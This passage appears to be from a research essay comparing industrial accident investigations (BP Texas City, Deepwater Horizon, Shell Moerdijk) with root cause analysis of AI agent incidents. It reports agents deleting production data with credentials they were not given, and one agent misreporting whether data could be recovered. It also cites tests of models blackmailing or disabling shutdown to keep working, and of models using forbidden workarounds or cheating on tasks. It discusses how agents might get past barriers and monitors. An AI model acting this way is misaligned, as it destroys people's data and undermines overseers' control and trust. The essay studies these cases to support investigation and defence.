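For this reason, engineers are supposed to count a layer only if neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer would disable it, and someone can check that it works. In the deleted-volume example, none of the company's three apparent layers would have qualified. The command that deleted the data also deleted the backups, the credential was not limited, and staff had switched off the approval prompts. If the company had counted all three, it might have predicted that one attempt in a thousand to delete production data would cause a permanent loss, when in fact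 every attempt would have.

In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson complains that most safety engineering methods assume that failures are independent because this makes the mathematics feasible, and so leave out poor management decisions that weaken several layers at once. This is partly a complaint about how people use the methods, since an engineer can add a shared cause to the calculation, as above, although it is much harder to add one that nobody has thought of.

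### Texas City: one refinery or the whole company?

In March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a stack that vented to the open air, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers parked close by, and injured about 180.

Several barriers had failed. A gauge misled the operators about the level in the tower, and a high-level alarm did not sound. Leveson adds that the tower had too few sensors above a certain point, perhaps because its designers assumed the liquid would never rise that far.

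BP's first report, in May 2005, focused on operators and supervisors who had not followed the start-up procedure. Its final report that December added underlying causes at the refinery, including unclear responsibilities and poor awareness of hazards. It recommended improving supervision, putting trailers in safer places and removing such stacks.

In 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot impose fines, traced the disaster to every level of BP. It criticised executives for cutting costs despite warnings about the refinery's condition. It recommended that BP appoint a board member with expertise in process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. It also asked the industry's standards body to write guidance on where companies may put trailers.

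At the agency's urging, BP had meanwhile commissioned an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel examined safety management at BP's five US refineries but did not investigate the cause of the explosion. It found that BP had judged its process safety by injury rates, which mostly reflect accidents such as falls. According to Leveson, it also found that BP had assigned corporate managers no responsibility for safety and left it to each site. The first of the panel's ten recommendations concerned the conduct of the company's leaders.

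The three investigations reached different levels of the company partly because they had different tasks. The panel also examined four refineries that had not exploded, an advantage accident investigators usually lack. If those refineries had the same weaknesses, the weaknesses alone can't explain why Texas City exploded and the others didn't, but they do suggest that repairing one refinery would leave BP at risk at the others.

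*Investigating Beyond the Human Machinery* (Mackenzie and Holmstrom, 2008), written by two Chemical Safety Board investigators, argues that trying to change operators' behaviour will not prevent major accidents. This is too absolute, because the BP accident would not have happened if an operator had stopped filling the tower. But BP could not count on the next operator to stop with the same gauge and alarm.

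### Deepwater Horizon: why did eight barriers fail together?

Five years later, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) is a thorough barrier analysis. More than 50 specialists contributed to it, and the team used fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could produce it.

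The report has eight key findings. Oil and gas got past the cement around the bottom of the well and then past the barriers inside the steel casing. The crew accepted a pressure test that should have warned them, noticed the flow too late, and failed to control it. They then sent the gas to a separator that vented it onto the rig, where the fire and gas system did not prevent it from igniting. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to close the well in an emergency, did not seal it.

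The Chemical Safety Board and a commission appointed by President Obama also investigated. Their conclusions differed from BP's mainly in identifying higher-level causes.

| Investigation | Main findings | Recommendations | Whom it held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP, 2010 | Eight barriers failed | 25, mostly on equipment, testing, well control and the oversight of contractors | Several companies, with many of the problems attributed to contractors |
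| National Commission, 2011 | Poor management at BP and its contractors, and weak regulation | An independent safety regulator and a safety institute run by the industry | The companies, the wider industry and the government |
| Chemical Safety Board, 2016 | Weaknesses in human factors, organisational learning, risk management and corporate governance | Better standards and guidance from regulators and industry bodies | No legal blame, but criticism of company management and of the rules |

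The contractors were Halliburton, which supplied the cement, and Transocean, which owned the rig. PBS's *8 Key Failures Led to Gulf Oil Spill, BP Report Says* (2010) describes both companies' anger at the blame they received. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP's investigation finds series of failures in Macondo blowout*, BP's head of safety denied that the report was an attempt to place blame and said his team had also criticised BP. Whatever the team intended, a list of barriers at the well draws attention to the people who built and operated them. Head-office decisions about budgets or deadlines are not barriers, so they are easy to leave out. Federal investigators who reported in September 2011 put the chief blame on BP, as the title of Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011) indicates.

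The arithmetic of LOPA gives a reason to look for deeper causes here. If eight independent barriers each failed one time in ten, all eight would fail together once in a hundred million attempts. BP's barriers therefore probably had weaknesses in common, although the figure overstates the case because some of the failures made others more likely. For example, once a large amount of gas had reached the rig, the fire and gas system had little chance of working. Because of this dependence, the eight barriers gave less protection than eight independent ones would have.

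The blowout preventer had the same problem within a single device. Its designers had duplicated important parts to make it very reliable. Leveson points out that they underestimated design faults that could disable the duplicates together, and did not account for business pressures that led to poor maintenance and delays in replacing its batteries. The accident also interfered with the device directly. According to Occupational Health & Safety, engineers who examined it found that pressure had buckled the drill pipe, so the device's blades could not cut the pipe properly.

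Federal investigators also learned that one of the preventer's control units had been leaking for 17 days, and that the crew carried out the required tests during that time. BP's daily reports recorded the leak. The investigators recommended requiring operators to report such irregularities, which would reveal a weakening barrier before anyone needs it.

### Moerdijk: an explosion in which the controls worked

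Of the three accidents, the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in June 2014 fits a barrier analysis least well. Staff had replaced the catalyst pellets in two reactors and were heating the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene. Some of the pellets stayed dry, the ethylbenzene reacted with them, and gas built up. A safety device then closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out. The device worked as designed, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves to control, and the explosion injured two people and threw debris 800 metres.

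Leveson found that no physical control had failed before the vessels burst. The engineers had designed the controls for other dangers, because a test in 1977 had found no reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst used at the time. Shell changed the catalyst but never repeated the test. Staff carried out dozens of quantitative risk analyses for the plant but left out this unit because they considered an explosion there unimaginable. LOPA could not have helped, because it starts from a scenario that somebody has written down.

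An investigator could still list several missing controls. The unit had no emergency stop button, too few temperature sensors and inadequate relief valves. But such a list can mislead, as the flow of nitrogen, which helps spread the liquid over the pellets, shows. The designers had specified 475 kilograms an hour, and the flow that night was only 240. Shell later worked out that the reactor needed about 1,700, so the obvious corrective action, restoring the specified flow, would still have provided little more than a quarter of the nitrogen needed.

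The official report, Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), goes much further than a list of this kind. It names four underlying causes:

- Shell did not identify and control the risks of changes to the plant and its processes.
- Important limits from the design never reached the work instructions, or reached them in the wrong form.
- The operators had reasons to stop the process and the means to do so, but wrongly let it continue.
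- Shell had not learned enough from an earlier incident at a plant in Nanhai, China.

The Board recommended that Shell reassess its old assumptions, carry out new risk analyses, and share lessons from incidents with the staff who manage safety risks. It also wanted inspectors to pay more attention to maintenance and start-ups.

Leveson's CAST analysis uses the same facts as the Board's but differs most in its judgement of the operators. The Board said they were wrong to continue, but also held Shell responsible for putting them in a position where they could not foresee the consequences. Leveson considers their actions appropriate, or at least understandable. Neither the panel operator nor the team leader had ever started this unit after a catalyst change, which happens only every three or four years. The design specified heating at 30°C an hour, but the work instructions did not include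 that limit, and the staff agreed on 50°C. Alarms and unstable readings had been normal in earlier start-ups. The control system could regulate normal production automatically, but operators had to control most of the start-up manually.

These details change the corrective actions. If the company sees the main problem as operators ignoring a rule to stop, it will probably remind them of the rule. Leveson instead recommends automatic assistance during start-ups, a study of what operators can realistically keep track of, and a check that whoever runs a start-up has done one before. Her recommendations also cover the catalyst supplier, which had changed its product and recorded the change only in a safety information sheet.

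The comparison favours CAST less than it might seem. Leveson calls the official report much better than most, and since she worked from it, many of her additions are questions she could not answer, such as why managers chose inexperienced staff. She also had to guess at parts of Shell's organisation. Her finding that almost every part of the system contributed, and that Shell should comprehensively redesign its safety management, gives managers little help in deciding what to do first. According to the Board, Shell could have foreseen the reaction by running a basic test when it changed the process, which would have been a very cheap first step.

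A checklist might have missed the need for it, because Shell already had a procedure for assessing the risks of changes. Staff had not followed that procedure. Inspectors of Shell's safety management system gave the plant some of the highest scores in the region. Post-mortem investigators who checked only whether a control existed would have recorded the procedure as present.

### Why companies have the same accident twice

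Shell had two warnings before the 2014 explosion at Moerdijk. In 1999, a reaction ran out of control at the same plant, and Shell added temperature safety devices but still maintained that a runaway was impossible there. In 2010, the temperature in a reactor of the same design at Nanhai rose hundreds of degrees above the expected maximum. Operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and mainly recommended changes to the hydrogen system. After both incidents, Shell made technical changes but kept the false assumption that led to the explosion.

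The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins found a similar pattern at BP. In *Failure to Learn*, his book about Texas City, he argues that BP had good opportunities to learn from earlier accidents, including some at other companies. He attributes its failure to do so largely to how it was organised. Sites had a great deal of independence, and bonuses rewarded profits and low injury rates much more than preventing explosions. On this view, better accident reports would have changed little, because the managers who received them had stronger reasons to focus on profits and injury rates.

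Linda Drupsteen and Peter Hasle asked employees in focus groups at seven organisations what prevented them from learning from incidents. Participants described difficulties at many stages, but most arose after the investigation, when the organisations were planning what to change. Similarly, hospital investigators often identified a cause and then recommended a reminder. Because the study relies on employees' own accounts, it may miss obstacles they had stopped noticing or never known about.

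Another possible explanation is that the information never arrives. Leveson cites a 1982 study by Kjellén in which the factor that best distinguished companies with high and low accident rates was how much top managers cared about safety, followed by the quality of the company's safety information system. Managers who care about safety probably also pay for good information systems, so the study does not establish how much the systems reduce accidents by themselves.

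Companies also reassure themselves with measures of the wrong danger. BP watched injury rates, and Moerdijk's main indicator of process safety was the number of leaks, which had been falling. Neither measure would detect a runaway reaction in advance. A leak count can also be incomplete. The Dutch Safety Board's *Emission of ethylene oxide at Shell Moerdijk* describes how more than 27 tonnes of the very hazardous gas escaped there unnoticed between November 2015 and January 2016.

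The leak began four months after the Board reported on the explosion, but that is too soon to judge whether Shell had learned from it. A Dutch court later fined Shell €2.5 million over both events, according to DutchNews' *Shell fined €2.5m over blast and leak at Moerdijk plant* (2019).

### What American rules require

Since 1992, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has required chemical plants to investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of a hazardous chemical, which includes near misses. The company must begin investigating within 48 hours, with a team that includes someone who knows the process. The report must describe the contributing factors and make recommendations, and the company must promptly resolve those recommendations and record what it did. OSHA does not require investigators to find a root cause, so a report can comply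 even if it identifies a faulty valve but not why the valve failed.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has parallel rules to protect the public, added a requirement to analyse root causes in 2017, dropped it in 2019 and restored it in 2024. The 2024 version applies to accidents serious enough that a plant must report them to the agency. The plant must use a recognised method and normally finish within 12 months. The rule defines a root cause as a fundamental, system-related reason for the incident, which would exclude an entry such as "operator error".

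The 2024 requirement for root cause analysis remains in place, and companies have until May 2027 to comply, but the EPA is revising the rule again. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in February, would weaken or remove many of the 2024 changes. Root cause analysis is not in its list of subjects for change or its table of expected savings, so the requirement may survive, although the proposal also covers compliance dates. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

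The EPA justifies the proposal partly by the lack of specific data showing that the rules reduce accidents. JD Supra's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports that the agency points to a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 rule. Accidents fell by 45% without a federal duty to look for root causes, so plants can become safer without one. But many companies already analysed root causes voluntarily, and the number of plants and their output may also have changed. The agency would have to compare similar plants that do and do not carry out such analyses to find out what the requirement adds.

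### Where the comparison breaks down

Chemical plants change slowly, but important limits still went missing at Moerdijk. Staff prepared the 2014 start-up from instructions written in 2011, which they had based on instructions from 2007. A company that deploys an AI agent may receive a new model several times a year, along with new tools and permissions. Shell lost track of one changed catalyst, so a company using AI agents can easily lose track of what it assumed about an earlier model.

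A laboratory could also have discovered the chemistry at Moerdijk by heating ethylbenzene with the new catalyst, and the result would have held for every later batch of the same composition. A deployer can test an agent in a copy of its systems, but an agent that passes may still behave differently with a different file or a slightly different instruction. Unlike a valve, an agent may also look for another way round a barrier that stops it.

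LOPA also depends on long records. Engineers can estimate how often a pump stops because the industry has run thousands of pumps for decades. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a particular model will use a credential it happens to find, and figures for its predecessor may not apply. A company that multiplied guesses of one in ten would get a precise-looking answer based on little evidence.

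The test of independence is still useful because a company can apply it without knowing failure rates. For any two layers, the company can ask what single event would disable both. If one agent approves another's deletions and both run on the same model, they may make the same wrong assumption about a credential, and the second agent then adds much less protection than its place on a list of controls suggests. A person who checks the volume's label, or a storage system that refuses the command, is less likely to fail for the same reason.

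## What changes when the agent's own judgment was among the causes?

Engineers don't need to consider beliefs to explain why a pump stopped, but the agent that deleted the volume acted on an assumption. Investigators can explain its bad decision by treating the model as a faulty component, as a decision-maker that misunderstood its situation, or as the product of training that rewarded the behaviour.

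If the model is a faulty component, investigators need its failure rate. They would give it many similar clean-up tasks, count how often it uses a credential nobody gave it, and repeat the test with other models. They don't have to know why it fails. If another model fails much less often, the company can switch.

If the agent had a false picture of the situation (Leveson's false process model), investigators need to reconstruct the information it had, such as the file's name, the text around the credential and the storage system's replies. They would look for whatever was missing or misleading, and check whether the agent acts differently when given the right information.

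If training produced the behaviour, most of the evidence lies outside the incident. A model rewarded for finishing tasks may have learned to use any access that helps it finish them. If so, it should do the same in unrelated tasks, more often when the task is hard, and sometimes even when it has the facts right. Consistent with this, the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a group that evaluates AI agents, found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them. Only the developer can check what its training rewarded, which is one reason METR wants outside investigators to be able to analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

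The same event can have more than one correct explanation, and an agent's training and its view of the situation can both contribute. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics," describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5's web searches returned fake defamatory content about Anthropic, and the model made up other results instead of reporting what it had found. Anthropic found that the model had taken the content as an attempt to hijack it with planted text, and that training had taught it to ignore such attempts.

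The essay also separates mistakes, where a system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly violates the user's intent. The fix depends on which it was. A simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough for a confused model, but a model that means to do harm will look for a way round it. In all ten cases of worrying behaviour that the essay reviews, investigators found a more innocent explanation. Because the authors picked the cases to make this point, the ten don't show how often such behaviour is innocent, but they are a good reason not to infer a motive from a deletion.

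### What an investigator would need to know

Ezell and colleagues give investigators a longer list of possible causes. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one job to the next. They include its training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools). Contextual factors are specific to one job and include the task, tools and available information. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Here "cognitive" is shorthand for flaws in observable behaviour.

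For the deleted volume, the framework might produce these hypotheses.

| Factor | Possible contribution | Information needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| System: training | The developer rewarded finished tasks, whatever access the agent used | Training documents and the change log for this version |
| System: prompt and scaffolding | No standing instruction limited the agent to credentials it had been given | The system prompt and the scaffolding's logs |
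| Context | The task set no limits, and no tool displayed the credential's reach | The user's prompt, the tools' replies and their state before and after |
| Observation | The agent overlooked a sign that the credential was for production | Reasoning text and actions, read against the full input |
| Understanding | It inferred "test only" from where the file was | Reasoning text and actions |
| Decision | It did not consider checking or asking | Reasoning text and actions |
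| Execution | It meant to delete a different volume | Reasoning text, compared with the command |

The deployer has some of this information and the developer has the rest, but neither necessarily keeps it for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreed with some customers to store nothing. Public incident databases have almost none of it. The researchers apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an outsider's email extract private data. They can tell from public information that the scaffolding failed to filter the email, but not whether the model mistook the email's instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

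The framework produces a list of hypotheses. Most of the cognitive ones depend on the agent's reasoning text, so they may be wrong if that text is wrong.

### A witness that can be run again

A modern model usually writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts. Investigators can read this text much as they would read a witness statement, and they can also ask the agent afterwards why it did what it did. The agent's reasons can be mistaken, as a human witness's can, but investigators can come close to returning the agent to the moment of the decision and seeing what it does the second time, which is impossible with a human.

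In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used reruns to test whether a model's stated reasons affect what it does. They took four models that had blackmailed someone in a test scenario, cut the reasoning at each sentence in turn, and let the model continue from there 100 times. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one declaring that the model's survival came first, had almost no effect on whether it went on to blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

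Influences can also be missing from the written reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases where it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted growing portions of that reasoning into a prompt that had no hint. The more they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had biased the reasoning slightly at many points, so a reader looking for a single bad step would not have found one.

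Tools for reading a model's internal activity have not yet solved this. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI investigators to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Investigators with such tools did no better than those with only the transcript. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding errors, so the tools may be more useful for investigating elaborate deception. For now, the researchers advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and ideally confirming them by experiment.

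### Resampling the deleted volume

In an experiment called resampling, investigators restore the files, tools and conversation to a point just before the decision, run the agent from there many times, and count how often each outcome occurs. Then they change one thing and repeat the runs.

Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 62 of 100 runs from the recorded situation. The investigators then add one fact to the storage system's reply, that the credential also reaches production, and the agent deletes the volume in 18 of 100 runs. The difference is 44 percentage points. Its standard error is

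√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 0.062

so the 95% interval extends about 12 points either way, from 32 to 56. Chance is a very poor explanation for a difference this large. Real effects can be bigger. Hopman and colleagues, whose work the model forensics essay describes, cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18% by removing one instruction about pursuing its goals.

The first 100 runs show that the deletion was not a fluke. The second 100 show that the missing fact mattered, which supports the false-picture reading. But in 18 of the second 100 runs, the agent still deleted the volume after being told what the credential could reach. The investigators need another explanation for those 18 runs, perhaps in the agent's training.

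The original deletion was a single run, so none of this proves what caused it. If 62 runs in 100 end in deletion without the fact stated and only 18 do with it stated, then stating it must prevent at least 44 of those 62 deletions. If these estimates are right and the original run was typical of the harmful ones, there is at least a 71% chance that stating the fact would have prevented the deletion.

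The added sentence may also have worked only because it mentioned production, which might make the agent more careful. To test this, the investigators could run a third set with a sentence of the same length that mentions production systems but not the credential. If deletions fall just as far, the detail about the credential's reach was not important.

A rerun is also reliable only if the restored situation matches the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored snapshots of 24 test situations in which tools sometimes failed at random. Because the snapshots left out the position of the random number generator, the restored copies differed from the live run in 9 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing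 them only with each other would have missed the problem. No language model took part in this test and the final scores never changed, so it is unclear how much such errors would distort a real investigation.

Companies often can't fully restore the conditions of an incident. They need at least the full transcript and a copy of the files, but outside services the agent used may have changed, and the developer may have withdrawn the model. Investigators who edit the agent's reasoning by hand may also underestimate how much that reasoning affected its decisions. Macar and colleagues found that models often ignored handwritten sentences, but their decisions changed much more when the replacements were sentences they might have written themselves.

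Resampling can test motives as well as facts. In a case from the model forensics essay, Kimi K2 Thinking had to make a small change to a program, but old errors in the code blocked it. In 13% of runs, it used a forbidden workaround instead of fixing them all. The investigators suspected something like laziness, in which case the model should use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If the model had misunderstood the rule, it should sometimes have advised others to leave the errors alone, but it never did. It also didn't hide the workaround from reviewers when given the chance. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though the model may have recognised the test.

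### Finding the step that mattered

Before they can resample, investigators have to choose which step to restart from, and a run may contain hundreds. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. In the example, the decision may have come before the delete command, when the agent first wrote that the credential was for test systems.

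Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the search for the decisive error, which they define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, they built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Their best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. The three experts who labeled the failures also found the task hard. They spent 84 hours on it between them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers.

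Accuracy has risen a lot since then. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly asked five recent commercial models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to name the step responsible for the failure. The models were right in 43% to 52% of short runs and 25% to 39% of long ones. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model first map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace errors along the map. Across the whole benchmark, this method identified the correct agent 72.3% of the time and the correct step 52.7% of the time.

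On text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, the same method reached 85.4% and 80.3%. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so they know the cause. Real incidents seldom have a single inserted error. The newer benchmark is also much easier. Simply asking the same underlying model for the step scores 17.9% on the old benchmark and 69.7% on the new one, perhaps because an inserted error stands out.

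A method can name the right step without correctly explaining what went wrong there. On the newer benchmark, DeFA identified the type of error only 41% of the time at best, and engineers need to know the type to choose a fix. Naming the right agent is even weaker evidence of a correct explanation. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), one model picked the right agent in about 60% of long runs but the right step in only 7%.

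*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses reruns instead of labels. Its test covers 62 failed runs in a simulated shop's back office, averaging 66 steps each. A model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one different action. The researchers restore the situation before that step, substitute the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They subtract the success rate of five reruns with the old action from the success rate with the new one, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help.

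The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but the models were too close to rank reliably. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. This is a warning about some label-based tests, on which always naming the last step scores 67% to 96%, according to work cited by Canale and Soulis. Canale and Soulis's own score measures whether a repair works, so a model can score well by catching an error late without identifying where it began.

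Five models also watched runs live, with one chance to step in before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol was the worst at preventing failures, though it was among the best at explaining them afterwards. Companies therefore shouldn't choose a model to monitor their agents based on how well it writes post-mortems.

### Sharing out responsibility

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, grade each factor's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1 rather than assuming that one step was decisive. A factor scores 1 if changing it alone would have prevented the harm. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, preventing it would have required changing both, so each scores ½. In general, the score is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other factors that must change before changing this one would prevent the harm. The scores are not shares of responsibility, so they need not add up to 1.

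Du and Chen tested this on a group of agents solving school mathematics problems and found that 95% to 98% of failures had joint causes. This is largely because they gave one agent the duty of combining the others' answers correctly, which made it partly responsible for nearly every error it let through. Most companies have reviewers with similar duties, however, and attributing a failure to a single culprit leaves those reviewers out.

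In one experiment, language models given simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault blamed someone every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". These were older open models and newer ones may do better, but a company that asks a model who caused an incident should expect it to blame someone even if nobody was at fault.

The grades are less helpful for the deleted volume. A narrower credential, separate backups or a check by the agent would each have prevented the loss, so each scores 1. To separate them, Du and Chen also ask who breached a duty, which depends on the rules. When they kept the causes fixed and changed only the standard of duty, who was found culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. If the company had no rule against removing prompts, the staff were a cause of the loss but did not breach a duty.

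### When the agent keeps trying

An agent's judgment also affects how well the barriers around it work. A barrier that fails one time in 1,000 is very good if a pump tests it once a year. If an agent makes 1,000 independent attempts to get past it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An agent can do better if it learns from its failures. If only one of 1,000 possible routes is open, an agent that picks a route at random each time has a 39% chance of finding it within 500 attempts. If the agent never repeats a failed route, the chance is 50%, and it is certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts. Agents can also pool what they learn. METR (2026) investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days through a shared message board, so their attempts were not independent.

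A failure rate measured on human slips or random faults is little help in predicting how often a control will fail against an agent that is trying to get past it. If the system stops the agent after five refusals and alerts someone, the chance of a breach falls to 0.5%, assuming its attempts are independent, and the company learns that the agent was trying to get past the control.

### Can anyone patch judgment?

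Some practitioners think investigating an agent's judgment is of little use because nobody can fix it. TinyFish, a software vendor, published an interview with a fictional investigator, a composite of people who do this work. He says, "There's no patch for judgment," and describes an agent that acted on an outdated document even though three others contradicted it. The post-mortem blamed the document index because the company could update it.

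There are several ways to change how an agent decides, and the easiest is to change its instructions. The model forensics essay describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism so they could finish some mathematics problems. They stopped doing this once the experimenters made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking stopped copying known answers into its solution when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. A company could require its agent to record what a credential gives access to before using it.

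Instructions don't always stop an agent from misbehaving. The essay reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that this was very hard to stop by prompting. Most of the cheating disappeared when the model played against a human, which suggests that its surroundings mattered more than the wording of the prompt.

A company can also choose another model. Canale and Soulis collected 62 failures from four small models doing the same kinds of task, and none came from the strongest model. Or the company can narrow the task, since Kimi used fewer forbidden workarounds when it had fewer errors to fix. An agent that only has to list the volumes it would delete has less reason to look for credentials.

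Training changes an agent's judgment most directly, but it is usually up to the developer and can go wrong. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025 by combining changes that had each looked beneficial. Deployers can influence judgment less directly by giving agents lessons from past failures. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses of failed runs into a system that writes reusable lessons for agents, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the same system without the diagnoses.

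The objection is still right that none of these fixes is guaranteed to work. Suppose the company changes the agent's instructions, reruns the critical moment 100 times and sees no deletions. The true deletion rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, if the agent comes across a production credential 60 times in its next 400 clean-ups, it could delete about two more volumes, so the company should also limit the credential's permissions.

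## What do companies that deploy agents conclude from their own incidents?

In three of the best-documented incidents from ordinary use, the companies involved tightened permissions, backups or reviews but explained little about the agent's judgment. These incidents involved vendors (here, companies that sell the agent tool or a service the agent acts on) as well as a deployer and a developer.

### Replit: a deletion during a freeze

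In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that the platform could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

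SaaStr names five causes in its own account:

- The development and live versions of the app shared one database.
- The agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters.
- It gave false information about recovery.
- It had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.
- Users had no way to plan with the agent without risking changes.

SaaStr accepts some of the fault because it never suspected that the two versions shared a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and didn't blame the customer. He announced automatic separation of the databases, better recovery and a planning-only mode. He also promised a refund and a post-mortem, according to NDTV. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database.

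It is unclear why the agent gave the wrong answer about recovery. SaaStr writes that the agent "lied" and tried to conceal the deletion, but it may have lacked the information. Although The Stack quotes Replit documentation that already described a rollback covering database changes, the agent was working without such documentation, according to SaaStr's own list. Replit has now given the agent the documentation, which should help if missing information was the cause, but won't help much if the agent would have given a false answer anyway. Replit could have distinguished between these explanations by rerunning the conversation with the documentation supplied.

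The eleven warnings are harder to explain. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty, and SaaStr repeats this in its list of causes. An explanation that a model writes after the event is only a hypothesis. Separate databases protect the live data whether or not the explanation is true, but SaaStr notes that users still can't enforce a freeze on the code.

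### PocketOS: four companies and one deletion

The incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, closely resembles the deleted-volume example. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the day after the incident.

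While working in a test environment, the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent used a credential it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data. Deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

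Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that didn't work, and Railway for deleting volumes without confirmation, storing backups with the data and issuing credentials that were too powerful. He says he would never have stored the credential if he had known what it could do. He leaves the model's responsibility for a separate article.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned credential had used an old route into the system. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that this route lacked the 48-hour delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere. Railway then added the delay to that route and extended it to backups. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the company's fullest explanation and promises to make it clearer how much access each credential gives.

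Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower credential. Crane writes that Railway's credentials could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit them to one project and even one environment, but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. PocketOS only needed to manage web addresses, and he does not describe an ordinary credential limited to that. Railway's permissions for outside apps are more detailed, but they have a different purpose.

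The first accounts were wrong about the backups. Railway had off-site copies and recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Crane believed that his newest usable backup was three months old, and his customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings by hand. More than 30 hours after the incident, by his account, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

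In both this incident and an earlier one at Replit, the data was recoverable, but the people who needed it had been misinformed about that. It would therefore have been a mistake to list "backups" as a missing control. An investigator using Leveson's model would have looked for the false information and found something else to fix. For example, Railway could tell customers in advance which off-site copies exist.

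News reports can also introduce errors. Leib calls Cursor a Railway product, but the two are separate vendors with different controls and different reasons to dispute the cause. A reader of that article could easily hold Railway responsible for Cursor's safeguards.

### Amazon: "user error" with the company's own tool

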